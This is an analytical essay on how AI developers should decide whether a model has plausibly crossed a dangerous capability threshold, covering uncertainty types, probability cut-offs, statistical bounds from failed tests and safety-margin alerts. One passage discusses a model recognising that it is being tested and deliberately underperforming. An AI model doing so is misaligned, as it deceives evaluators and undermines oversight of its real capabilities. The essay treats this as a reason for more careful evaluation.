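The precautionary principle is a guideline in environmental and health policy for acting against dangers that science has not yet established. COMEST, UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science, published a definition in 2005, which New World Encyclopedia's *Precautionary principle* reproduces. The definition calls for steps to prevent or reduce morally unacceptable harm that people might cause, when the harm is "scientifically plausible but uncertain". COMEST wanted judgements of plausibility to be based on scientific analysis. In 2000, the European Commission had similarly asked for "reasonable grounds for concern".

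Mere possibilities should be excluded because they support every course of action. It is possible that Model M's filters would prevent an attack, and also that they would hinder a vaccine researcher who was about to stop an epidemic. If possibility were enough, the developer would have to both switch the filters on and leave them off. To justify precautions, a danger needs supporting evidence that the opposite possibility lacks.

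*The precautionary principle and medical decision making* (Resnik, 2004) defends a version of the principle that calls for reasonable measures against threats that are both serious and plausible. Resnik recommends judging plausibility by the criteria scientists apply to hypotheses generally, such as consistency, coherence and explanatory power. The idea that some nanoparticles damage the lungs does well by these criteria, because some of them resemble asbestos fibres, which are known to cause such damage. It is much less plausible that tiny self-copying robots will consume the planet, since there are serious doubts about whether anyone could build one.

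These criteria help to compare hypotheses, but they don't set a threshold for calling one plausible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists how plausible a threat must be among the questions that two of the best-known formulations raise. Requiring less evidence before acting against worse harms is reasonable, but it can lead people to confuse how strong the evidence is with how strong it needs to be. The result of Model M's trial is equally weak evidence whether the harm would affect ten people or ten million.

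### Plausible but improbable

Nicholas Rescher's book *Plausible Reasoning* (1976) treats plausibility as a separate measure from probability, with its own rules. On his account, a claim's plausibility depends on how reliable its sources are, such as a witness, an instrument or a well-tested theory. People may presume a plausible claim is true until something with better support counts against it.

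The two measures give different results when several claims must all be true. Suppose an attack needs five steps, and the developer thinks Model M has an 80% chance of being able to get a novice through each one. If the steps are independent, the chance that it can get a novice through all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Rescher instead treats a combination of claims as only as plausible as its least plausible part, so success at all five steps is as plausible as success at any one of them.

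The probabilities of a claim and its denial also have to add up to 100%, so if there is a 70% chance that a model has reached a threshold, there is a 30% chance that it hasn't. Plausibility has no such rule, so a claim and its denial can both be plausible when good sources conflict. This explains how METR could call a crossing plausible in its review even though most of the researchers doubted it.

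A long story can remain plausible even when it is very unlikely. If each of twenty steps has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all of them is about 1%. People are bad at noticing this. In a 1983 study by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, one group of professional forecasters estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off relations. They gave higher estimates than a second group, which considered only the break in relations. A detailed threat scenario for an AI model could easily lead a safety committee to overestimate its probability in the same way.

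### The numbers people hear

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, later recalled that a State Department colleague asked him what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which alarmed the colleague, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. A company's safety committee could likewise agree that a model "may have reached" a threshold while its members disagree about how likely that is.

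Kent proposed giving the words fixed meanings. "Almost certain" would mean about 93%, "probable" about 75% and "probably not" about 30%. He gave "possible" no number and reserved it for cases where analysts could not responsibly give odds.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses a similar scale, on which "very likely" means a probability above 90%. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por tested the scale in an experiment published in 2009. They showed 223 people 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability each sentence conveyed. Some participants saw only the sentences, some could also look at the panel's table of definitions, and others read versions with the numerical range printed beside the words.

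Participants tended to read the terms as probabilities closer to 50% than those in the table. They often took "very likely" to mean about a two-in-three chance, and access to the table did little to correct them. Printing the numbers in the sentence helped more. Budescu and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger 2014 study covering 24 countries and 17 languages.

So a fixed scale does little if it stays in an appendix, and a developer that means 20% would do better to write "20%" each time. But this only works for words that stand for probabilities. If Souter and Rescher are right about "plausible", a developer that defined it as "10% to 30%" would be replacing it with a different concept. The developer would also need to estimate a probability, and it may have no defensible way to do that for a new kind of model.

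### Four readings of "plausibly reached"

A developer who announces that a model has plausibly reached a threshold could mean any of the following:

1. Its evidence does not rule out that the model has reached the threshold.
2. Given the evidence, the probability that the model has reached the threshold is above a stated number.
3. There is a specific account of how the model meets the threshold, evidence supports that account, and nobody has defeated it.
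4. A reasonable share of qualified experts think that the model has reached the threshold.

On the weakest reading, a model has plausibly reached a threshold if its developer has not ruled that out. A new, untested model has therefore plausibly reached every threshold in the framework, unless the developer can point to general knowledge, for example that models of that size have never come close. This reading is crude, but it gives the developer a reason to start testing.

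To use the probability reading, the developer needs a starting estimate. If 3 of the last 10 comparable models turned out to have reached the threshold, the developer might start at 30%, well above a cut-off of, say, 10%. If the model is the first of its kind, one careful person might start at 2% and another at 40%, with no test results to narrow the gap between their estimates.

Requiring a supported account creates the opposite problem. If nobody knows anything about the model, there is no account to support, so the developer can avoid the finding by not investigating. But complete ignorance is rare. A developer that knows it trained the model on more biology than an earlier model that helped novices already has the beginnings of an account. A developer that has avoided the obvious tests is in much the same position as Hacking's mate would be if he had never opened the log, and a framework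 could refuse to let it benefit from the missing results.

Experts judging an untested model would have to rely mostly on their general views about AI. If four out of ten thought the model had reached the threshold, that fraction would mostly depend on which ten people the developer had asked.

Suppose a model passes every proxy test. It answers the written questions, and specialists rate its plans highly. But the attack has one essential step, and novices using the model have failed all 30 attempts at a harmless stand-in for it.

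Whether the developer has ruled out the threshold depends on its standard for ruling out. If the model fails all thirty of thirty independent attempts, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 10%. But that figure holds only for the conditions the testers tried. The model might do better with different prompts or tools, just as Harding and Sharadin's vase expert might do better in a room that wasn't badly lit. A developer that insisted on excluding every such possibility would never finish testing.

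Probability handles essential steps well. If a model reaches the threshold only by getting novices through every step, the chance that it has reached the threshold can't be higher than the chance that it can get them through the hardest step. The developer still has to justify its estimate of that chance, but if the estimate is 3%, excellent results on the other steps can't raise the total above 3%. An average of the test scores would hide this limit.

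On the account reading, the passed tests support an account in which the model guides a novice through the whole attack, but the failed step defeats that account. Someone could restore it by showing that better elicitation gets the model past the step, or that attackers can easily get help with the step elsewhere. Testers can check either claim. The weakness of this reading is that someone has to decide when an account has been defeated, and a company that wants to release its model may decide this too soon.

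Experts would probably split, some giving more weight to the many passes and others to the one failure. Counting them would show how many were worried but not what they disagreed about. Three out of ten might think the model could manage the failed step with better prompts, or they might accept that it can't but think a model that helps with everything else has crossed the threshold anyway.

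## Risk, strict uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance

Three members of a safety committee can agree that a model may have reached a threshold but be uncertain about different things. One doesn't know how likely it is, another doesn't know what would count as reaching the threshold, and the third worries about a danger that nobody on the committee has thought of. More testing might show how likely it is that the model has reached the threshold, but it can't determine what a word in the policy means, and it will reveal an unimagined danger only by luck.

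### Risks that can be measured

An insurer can estimate from past fires how many of the 10,000 houses it covers will burn down next year, even though it can't say which ones. It can then treat the losses as an ordinary cost and spread them across its customers. Someone who opens a new kind of business has no past cases to count. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight called the first situation risk and the second uncertainty. He used the distinction to explain profit. Competition should eliminate any profit from dangers that everyone can price, so he thought profit had to come from dangers that no one can price.

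Knight distinguishes risk from uncertainty by whether people can form a group of similar cases. If they can, they can work out how the outcomes will be distributed, either by calculation, as with dice, or by counting past cases, as with fires. Under uncertainty the situation is too unusual to belong to a group, so people act on opinion. A developer is close to this position when it tests the first model with a new ability.

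Knight also mentioned, in passing, events "so revolutionary and unexpected" that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgement. Later writers put these events in a separate category.

### Two ways for knowledge to fall short

Risk assessors usually multiply the likelihood of each outcome by how good or bad it would be. This can go wrong when people lack a sound basis for the likelihoods, or when they can't agree on the outcomes or list them all. Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, combined these two problems in a four-cell matrix and matched each cell with suitable methods.

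| | Knowledge of likelihoods | Knowledge of outcomes | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Sound | Sound | Risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis |
| Strict uncertainty | Problematic | Sound | Scenarios, sensitivity tests, calculation with ranges, rules such as choosing the best worst case or the least regret |
| Ambiguity | Sound | Problematic | Multicriteria mapping, Q-method, interactive modelling, workshops that record disagreement |
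| Ignorance | Problematic | Problematic | Reversible steps, flexible commitments, adaptable institutions, several approaches at once |

Stirling accepts ordinary risk assessment for things like airline safety statistics and familiar diseases, but warns of surprises even there. Under strict uncertainty, which is Knight's uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes, but neither records nor models support a single set of probabilities. The methods in that row show how a decision changes when the assumptions change.

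Ambiguity can remain after the outcome has happened. *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* (Stirling, 2012) points out that much of the controversy over genetically modified crops is about what counts as harm. Harm could include damage to health or ecosystems, the loss of small farmers' livelihoods, or a few companies' control over seed. A regulator with perfect forecasts of all of these would still have to decide which matters most. In multicriteria mapping, each participant scores the options by their own criteria and weights, so everyone can see which disagreements change the ranking. Q-method groups people by how they rank a set of statements.

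Ignorance covers outcomes that nobody has considered. The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer had seemed inert and harmless, and early assessors didn't think of ozone damage at all. Calculating probabilities more carefully wouldn't have helped them, but a way to withdraw the chemicals quickly would have.

Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, warns against assigning each problem to a single cell of the matrix. He describes the matrix as "not a taxonomy", since the four conditions typically occur together. The conditions also describe what a particular person knows, so two people can reasonably place the same problem in different cells, and a new study can move it to another. This makes the matrix harder to use as a rule. If placement depends partly on judgement, a company can choose the cell whose methods are most convenient, and outsiders can object only if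 it has given its reasons.

### Another scheme with the same words

The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), an independent body that advises on managing risks, uses a related scheme from a team led by the sociologist Ortwin Renn. *A New Approach to Risk Evaluation and Management* (Klinke and Renn, 2002) had earlier distinguished strategies based on risk, precaution and discourse. The council's current version (IRGC, 2017) classifies knowledge about a risk as simple, complex, uncertain, ambiguous or a combination of these.

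IRGC uses "complexity" to mean difficulty in tracing and measuring the causes of a harm, as when a failure in an electricity grid spreads to hospitals. It thinks research and expert technical work can normally deal with this difficulty. Stirling's matrix has no cell for complexity. A complicated chain of causes may or may not leave people with probabilities they can defend, and the matrix records only which of these is the case.

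The two schemes also define "ambiguity" differently. IRGC uses it for divergent views of a risk, including views of how likely the harm is. If two experts agree exactly on what would count as reaching a threshold, but one puts the probability at 5% and the other at 50%, IRGC could call this ambiguity, whereas in Stirling's terms it is strict uncertainty. His narrower sense is more useful for thresholds because experts who disagree about the probability may need more data, but if they disagree about what the threshold means, someone has to decide what it is for.

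IRGC treats ignorance, where nobody is aware of the hazard, as one of the things that can go wrong when people first frame a problem. This stage comes before its four categories apply, and none of the four is specifically for ignorance.

### Three questions to ask of a threshold

A developer can turn Stirling's distinctions into questions for the people who assess its model:

1. Do you agree what reaching the threshold would consist of?
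2. Could you defend one probability that the model has reached it?
3. Is the list of dangers complete?

Answering "no" to these questions indicates ambiguity, strict uncertainty and ignorance respectively. It makes sense to ask about meaning before probability, because a probability has to be the probability of something. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) applies the same principle. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* states that the uncertainty about a question is "literally unquantifiable" if assessors can't make the question well defined. Even when the question is well defined, assessors may be unable to judge how much a gap in the evidence matters.

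Model M's threshold depends on whether the model can "significantly help" a novice. The developer can check whether the assessors agree on what that means by showing them an invented result. Suppose the eight-week trial is over and they all accept that 45% of novices succeed with Model M and 25% without it. One assessor says the model has reached the threshold because it nearly doubled the success rate. Another says it hasn't, because the task is only one stage of making a weapon. Repeating the trial wouldn't settle this, because they already accept the result and disagree about what "significantly help" means. The developer can discover this ambiguity in an afternoon, before running the trial.

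Now suppose the assessors settle on a definition that requires the model to raise novices' success on this task by at least 20 percentage points. The small trial's estimate of the effect is exactly 20 points, with a wide margin of error. An assessor who started with no view about the effect would now put the chance that Model M meets the definition at about 50%. Another assessor remembers that earlier models made little difference, so she started by expecting an effect near zero, probably within 10 points either way. After the same trial, she should put the chance at about 5%.

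Both did the arithmetic correctly. Good records on comparable models would settle which starting point to use and make the problem one of risk. Without them, the developer faces strict uncertainty, with a range from 5% to 50%.

Nobody can be sure that the list of dangers is complete. We can't give an example of a danger missing from Model M's list, because naming it would put it on the list. But some signs should make a developer less confident that the list is complete, such as abilities that appeared without anyone training for them, surprises in earlier tests, or a set of threat scenarios that all came from the same few specialists. Model M's testers used written questions and one laboratory task, so they would probably not have noticed a kind of help that neither called for.

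The determination also involves some risk in the narrow sense. Anyone who accepts the small trial's design should agree on how often chance alone would produce a gap as wide as the one it found. So all four conditions apply to one model and one threshold. The developer can calculate the sampling error, give a range for the effect's size, decide what "significantly" means, and keep the release reversible in case it has overlooked something.

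### Does a rational person always have a probability?

Many statisticians and decision theorists think Knight's distinction is a mistake. Stirling, Hayes and Delborne (2018) report in *Towards inclusive social appraisal* that Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, hold that subjective probability is the only coherent way to compare options with uncertain outcomes.

Leonard Savage gave this view its standard form in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if they assign a single probability to each possibility and a single value to each outcome, then choose the option with the highest expected value. One of these conditions is the sure-thing principle. If two options would give the same result in some circumstance, that circumstance shouldn't affect the choice between them.

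A probability of this kind doesn't need records. A developer could offer a committee member a choice between winning a prize if Model M turns out to be over the threshold and winning the same prize if a ball drawn at random from a bag of 100 is red. If the member prefers the bag when it holds more than 20 red balls and the model when it holds fewer, their probability that the model is over the threshold is 20%. On this view, probabilities can rest on better or worse information, but a developer always has a probability to use and needs only one decision rule.

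Knight conceded much of this. He wrote that in a single case there is "no difference for conduct" between risk and uncertainty, since people turn their opinions into odds and act on them. He added that an intelligent person would hardly ever treat a case as completely isolated, except perhaps when their life or whole fortune was at stake.

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that no single probability can explain. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. People choose between two pairs of bets:

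- $100 if the ball is red, or $100 if it is black. Many choose red.
- $100 if the ball is red or yellow, or $100 if it is black or yellow. Many of the same people choose black or yellow.

Choosing red in the first pair implies that red is more probable than black. In the second pair, yellow wins under either bet, so choosing black or yellow implies that black is more probable than red. People who make both choices seem to be avoiding bets with unknown odds, which Savage's theory gives them no reason to do. Ellsberg called the unknown odds "ambiguity", and economists still do. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites a similar use of the term in medicine. In Stirling's terms this is strict uncertainty, because everyone agrees on what counts as a black ball.

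Ellsberg reported that some people wanted to keep their choices after they had seen the conflict, including Savage when Ellsberg last tested him. This doesn't prove that the choices are rational, but it makes it harder for a Bayesian to dismiss them as mistakes that, like errors in arithmetic, give us no reason to revise the theory.

Imprecise probability theory offers a stronger reply because it shows how someone could make Ellsberg's choices without being confused. When the evidence doesn't support a single probability, the theory represents a belief by a range of probabilities. In the urn, the probability of red is exactly one third, but the probability of black could be anything from zero to two thirds. A person who judges each bet by its lowest probability of winning will choose red in the first pair (one third against zero) and black or yellow in the second (two thirds against one third).

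This rule breaks the sure-thing principle. Other versions of the theory drop Savage's assumption that a person can always rank any two options. A committee member might pay up to 5 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if Model M is over the threshold, sell one for 50 cents or more, and refuse to trade in between. Nobody could use those prices to guarantee them a loss, so the argument that incoherent odds cost money doesn't require them to name a single probability. *Methods for representing uncertainty* (Zio and Pedroni, 2013) includes imprecise probability in its review of methods for industrial safety.

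The Bayesian is also right that the filters must be either on or off. If safeguards are worth using whenever the probability is above 10%, a developer that leaves them off is acting as though the probability were lower, but that doesn't give it a reason to believe so. If the defensible range ran from 15% to 50%, everyone would agree to switch the filters on, and following Savage's rule would do no harm. The distinction matters most when the range includes 10%, as a range from 5% to 50% does, because whoever picks the single number then also makes the decision.

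Savage's theory also tests only whether one person's beliefs and choices fit together. The public can't use it to decide whether to trust the assessor who says 5% or the one who says 50%, since both are consistent. Stirling accepts that anyone can assign subjective probabilities under uncertainty, but denies that combining them produces a single objective answer.

Ambiguity and ignorance are largely outside this dispute, because Savage's method needs a list of circumstances and outcomes. He meant it for what he called "small worlds", where a person can draw up such a list. A developer can add "something else" to the list and give it a probability, but will struggle to say how bad "something else" would be.

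### Why institutions prefer to call it risk

Stirling, in *Politics in the language of uncertainty*, uses "incertitude" as the general word for incomplete knowledge because people so often use "uncertainty" for something they have already reduced to a number. He gives the example of nuclear power, where regulators used models to estimate that a given reactor would release a large amount of radioactivity less than once in a million years. He calculates an actual rate of about one release for every 4,000 years of a reactor's operation, based on the meltdown at Chernobyl and the three at Fukushima. The Fukushima meltdowns had a common cause, so it may be fairer to count them as one accident, which halves the rate but still leaves it at more than a hundred times the regulators' estimate.

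The example shows that the modellers were overconfident, but it doesn't explain why. Stirling thinks institutions have motives for presenting everything as risk, because a single number helps them justify a decision, win trust and acceptance, and manage blame if things go wrong. They can act on these motives without being dishonest. He also looked at 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. He reports that many gave tiny ranges of uncertainty or none, yet their results differed by orders of magnitude. Together the studies could support almost any ranking of the technologies, so an official who needed a "science-based" reason for a decision could have found one.

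His evidence for the motives comes largely from his own years on advisory committees. After he and his colleagues mapped the views of leading advisers on genetically modified crops, civil servants told him that results in this form would be "absolutely no use" to policymakers. But when he presented them to the minister, Mo Mowlam, she was glad to have the alternatives laid out. The demand for a single answer had come from the people around her. He notes that the Bank of England already publishes its committee members' differing recommendations on interest rates, with their reasons, and still sets a rate.

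Institutions can also gain by exaggerating what they don't know. Stirling lists tobacco, asbestos and leaded petrol among the industries whose regulatory histories included self-serving interpretations of uncertainty. An AI company that wanted to delay safeguards could likewise describe a fairly well-measured danger as too uncertain to act on.

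## When the chance can be estimated

A developer with good records on comparable models can sometimes defend a single probability that its new model has reached a threshold. It then faces risk in the narrow sense, and can calculate the probability above which it should apply safeguards. That probability depends on how burdensome the safeguards are and how much harm they would prevent. For severe harms, it is often far below 50%.

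### The probability cut-off

Suppose safeguards cost C whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous. If the model is over the threshold, they avert a loss of L, and if it isn't, they avert nothing. Let p be the probability that the model is over the threshold. On average the safeguards avert p × L, so they are worth their cost when p × L is greater than C. Dividing both sides by L gives the rule:

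> Apply the safeguards when p is greater than C/L.

The probability cut-off is C/L. If C is $20 million and L is $2 billion for Model M, the cut-off is 1%.

C includes computing, staff time and the burden on students and vaccine researchers whose questions the filters block. L is smaller than the damage an attack would do, because most dangerous models will never lead to one. Suppose Model M is over the threshold. If an attack would do $100 billion of damage and the filters would make it 2 percentage points less likely, L is $2 billion. C and L have to cover the same period.

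"More likely than not" would be far too strict a trigger standard here. If the developer put the probability at 40%, it would leave the filters off under that standard, saving $20 million at an expected loss of $800 million. A 50% cut-off would be right for Model M only if L were $40 million.

More expensive safeguards have a higher cut-off. If delaying the release would cost $400 million and avert the same $2 billion loss, the developer should delay only when p is above 20%. A probability of 5% would justify the filters but not the delay. A framework that uses one trigger standard for all its safeguards will apply the expensive ones too readily or the cheap ones too late.

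The rule counts everyone's losses, not only the company's. A company that paid all of C but bore only 1% of L would have a private cut-off of 100%, so it would never gain by switching the filters on. The rule also treats a small chance of a huge loss as no worse than a certain loss of the same average size. People who would pay extra to avoid a catastrophe should use a larger L, which lowers the cut-off.

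### How a test result changes the probability

Suppose one in ten comparable models has turned out to be above the threshold, so the developer starts by estimating a 10% chance that Model M is above it. Model M then fails a test that 80% of models below the threshold fail, but only 16% of models above it fail. The failure is five times as likely if Model M is below the threshold as it is if Model M is above it.

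Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be over the threshold, and 16 of those would fail the test. Of the 900 below it, 720 would fail. So 16 of the 736 models that fail are over the threshold, or about 2.2%. Failing the test lowers the odds that a model is over the threshold by a factor of five, from 1:9 to 1:45.

The result is reassuring, but 2.2% is still more than twice the cut-off, so the filters should go on. To bring the probability from 10% to below 1%, a result has to be more than 11 times likelier for a model below the threshold. The developer can therefore work out in advance that the model failing this one test couldn't justify leaving the filters off. If the model also failed a second, independent test of the same quality, the probability would fall to about 0.4%, but a second test with the same blind spots as the first would reduce it much less.

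*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to tests in which people or programs try to get harmful output from a model. A test result changes the odds that a model is dangerous only if dangerous and safe models produce that result at different rates. If a technique works on 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, one failure of the technique cuts the odds of danger by a factor of nine. If it works on 90% of both, a failure leaves the odds unchanged. The paper also considers a model that gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts. If the model's true rate of harmful answers is either 1 in 1,000 or half that, this result cuts the odds of the higher rate by less than a quarter. A 10% probability of the higher rate would fall only to about 8%.

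A model might also recognise that it is being tested and do badly on purpose. If dangerous models failed the test 40% of the time instead of 16%, Model M's failure would leave a probability of about 5% that it is dangerous. Developers have begun to look for this behaviour. For example, the assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

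### What repeated failures exclude

If Model M fails a task 60 times out of 60, its true success rate could still be above zero. To find an upper bound, the developer calculates the success rate r at which 60 straight failures would have a 5% chance. Solving (1 − r)⁶⁰ = 0.05 gives r ≈ 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.

| Independent attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
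|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

*Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the same calculation in reverse. A bound of r requires log(0.05)/log(1 − r) failures, rounded up, so a bound of 1% requires 299.

The attempts have to be independent. If the 60 attempts were ten at each of six tasks, and the model either can do a task or can't, the developer has only six observations. The upper bound on the share of similar tasks the model can do is then 39%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results published by AI developers and found that they counted different things. OpenAI's figure came from repeated attempts at one task, while Anthropic's counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each. Neither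 number can be used directly in the formula. A "0%" reported without the counts is even less informative, since it could mean none out of five or, after rounding, four out of a thousand.

For very rare failures, larger tests soon stop being practical. Kaur compares the odds that a model has a given harm rate with the odds that it has half that rate. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 independent prompts without a harmful answer can't halve its odds relative to the lower one. Kaur also audited eight sets of tests and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Better elicitation helps more than extra prompts because it raises the chance that each attempt exposes a dangerous model.

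Testers may also want to keep checking the results and stop when they look good enough, which can invalidate an ordinary confidence bound. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses an upper bound on the total probability of all the kinds of failure testers haven't yet seen, which remains valid no matter when they stop. The researchers compared the bound with the true probability by simulating 1,000 rounds of testing. Each round drew 3,000 sessions from a collection of 4,961 in which they knew how common every failure was. A developer rarely has such a collection, and future users may behave differently from those in the sample.

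### Success rates and thresholds

A model's success rate on a task is different from the probability that the model has reached the threshold, and only that probability can be compared with the cut-off. An upper bound of 4.9% on the success rate therefore doesn't mean there is a 4.9% chance that the model has reached the threshold. Suppose 10,000 attempts show that Model M succeeds at a task almost exactly 5% of the time. The probability that it has reached the threshold is close to zero if the threshold requires a 20% success rate, and close to 100% if it requires 2%.

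Attackers can also try more than once. With a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

For tasks with several steps, the danger also depends on what happens after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI agent that has failed ten out of ten attempts at each of four steps. It calculates how many further attempts at individual steps the agent could make before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress, because it then doesn't need an unbroken run of successes.

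Both figures depend on the assumption that the agent never does better in use than it did when testers placed it at the start of each step, and the test record can't confirm this. A threshold that mentions a success rate should therefore specify how many attempts an attacker gets and whether failed attempts set the attacker back. Otherwise the same results could put a model on either side of the threshold.

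### Showing that an effect is absent

The difference in success rates in Model M's small trial is not statistically significant, so the developer could truthfully report "no statistically significant uplift". But the same data are consistent with an improvement of 49 percentage points. A smaller trial would have been less likely to show a significant difference, so a developer who relies on this phrase benefits from testing fewer people.

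Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found "no statistically significant changes" on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. In a study with 610 participants, it also found no statistically significant difference between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro in how well they manipulated people. Google DeepMind had other evidence in both areas, but these findings alone don't show that the newer model was no more capable.

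To show that an effect is too small to matter, the developer needs to choose a margin before the trial. It might decide that an increase of less than 10 percentage points in novices' success would be harmless. It could then conclude that Model M gives no meaningful help only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies below 10 points. A small trial no longer favours the developer under this rule, because its interval will be too wide. If a quarter of novices succeed with or without the model, the developer needs about 290 people in each group for an 80% chance of passing, or about 75 with a margin of 20 points.

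The developer should choose the margin before seeing the results, because its size makes so much difference. If the interval ended at 17 points, a margin of 20 would then look reasonable. Kaur points out that medicine learned a similar lesson from disasters such as thalidomide. In early drug approvals, an absence of observed harm in small trials had counted as evidence of safety. Regulators now expect researchers to register their plans in advance and run trials large enough to detect the effect.

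AI testers are only starting to adopt these habits. The Canadian AI Safety Institute and NIST, the American standards agency, have proposed guidelines under which testers would report confidence intervals. But *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found virtually no guidance on which statistical methods to use with fewer than 100 test items, a range that includes many expensive trials. Results from larger tests can also be misleading. *evalci* (2026) re-examined a public ranking of language models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Statistical significance matters when a developer clears a new model because it scores slightly below an older model that the developer considers safe.

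### Safety margins and early warnings

A developer can allow for some of these errors by setting an alert below the threshold. Suppose specialists think that a model able to give novices significant help would score about 60 on a test. Models might gain 8 points before the next full assessment, better elicitation might add 5, and the measured score might be 4 points too low. An alert at 43 allows for all three. The EU's Code of Practice calls for a safety margin for similar reasons.

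Lowering the alert catches more dangerous models but also flags more harmless ones. The probability cut-off helps decide how low to set it. Model M starts with a 10% probability of being over the threshold. A score below the alert brings that probability under the 1% cut-off only if such a score is more than 11 times as likely for a model under the threshold as for one over it. If the alert wrongly flags 20% of models under the threshold, it can miss at most about 7% of models over it.

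Google describes its alerts as "marginally earlier" than its critical capability levels (CCLs). It may test more often, or move the alerts, if models are improving too quickly for the gap to remain adequate. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro says the company also includes a safety margin when deciding whether a model may have reached a CCL. If it can't rule out that the model has, it labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies mitigations accordingly. The report doesn't quantify the margin.

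Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert for cyberattacks. In one set of tests, it solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, such as writing code to exploit a known flaw, while Gemini 2.5 models had solved six. Testers gave the models between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty, and counted a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro found an unintended shortcut on two of the 11, but specialists counted these because they thought it could probably have solved them as intended.

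Because only one challenge remained unsolved, the test could no longer measure how far the model was from the critical level. Google DeepMind had also prepared 13 harder challenges that simulated whole attacks, and Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. The company concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, but kept its mitigations in place as a precaution. If the 13 challenges were a random sample of realistic attacks, the upper bound on the share the model could complete would still be about 21%. The result supports the company's conclusion, but specialists still had to judge whether the possibility that the model could complete some realistic attacks mattered.

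Outsiders also need to know when the standard for judging a model changes, as an earlier alert shows. In August 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had reached the early alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The company needed more study to decide whether the model had also reached the critical level, so it released the model with extra mitigations. By November it had concluded that the model hadn't.

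Gemini 3 Pro, released that month, did not trigger the same alert, although it had improved on some biology tests. By then, Google had revised its framework to focus more directly on expected real-world harm. The new definition may well be better, but the missing alert isn't evidence that the newer model was less capable. Google's current framework also allows it to update an alert after a model reaches it, if the company judges that the risks are acceptable and the critical level is still distant. This is sensible when an alert was too sensitive, but it could also let a developer keep postponing a difficult decision unless the developer publishes the old level, the new one and the reasons for the change.

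### Limits on the risk itself

The probability cut-off comes from weighing the benefit of safeguards against their cost, whereas limits in fields like aviation apply to the risk itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the American limit on catastrophic aircraft failure as one in a billion per flight hour. In British nuclear power, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is "unacceptable", and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable".

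A limit of this kind could also determine a trigger standard. Suppose a government allowed a model to add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophic attack per year, and Model M would add a 2% chance if it were over the threshold and had no filters. The developer could then leave the filters off only if p, the probability that Model M is over the threshold, were at most 0.5%, regardless of what the filters cost.

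*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) discusses using limits on risk directly, to make decisions about a model, and indirectly, for example to help set capability thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 7% for risk tolerance because readers had to infer the tolerable risk from the capability thresholds. It recommended that the company state the most risk it would accept in each area, ideally as a probability and a severity, such as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage.

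Some people want "red lines", limits that no benefit could outweigh. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the idea to humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints. A red line can forbid an action even when the cost-benefit rule would allow it. It still needs a trigger standard, because a developer may be unsure whether its model has crossed the line.

### When the numbers are guesses

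One objection is that nobody knows L. Google DeepMind calls its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks "highly uncertain" because there is little historical and empirical data. It uses them to prioritize scenarios and roughly gauge the scale of the harm. Including even a tiny chance of human extinction in L can lower the cut-off so far that every new model triggers every safeguard. The user's initial assumption would then determine the result.

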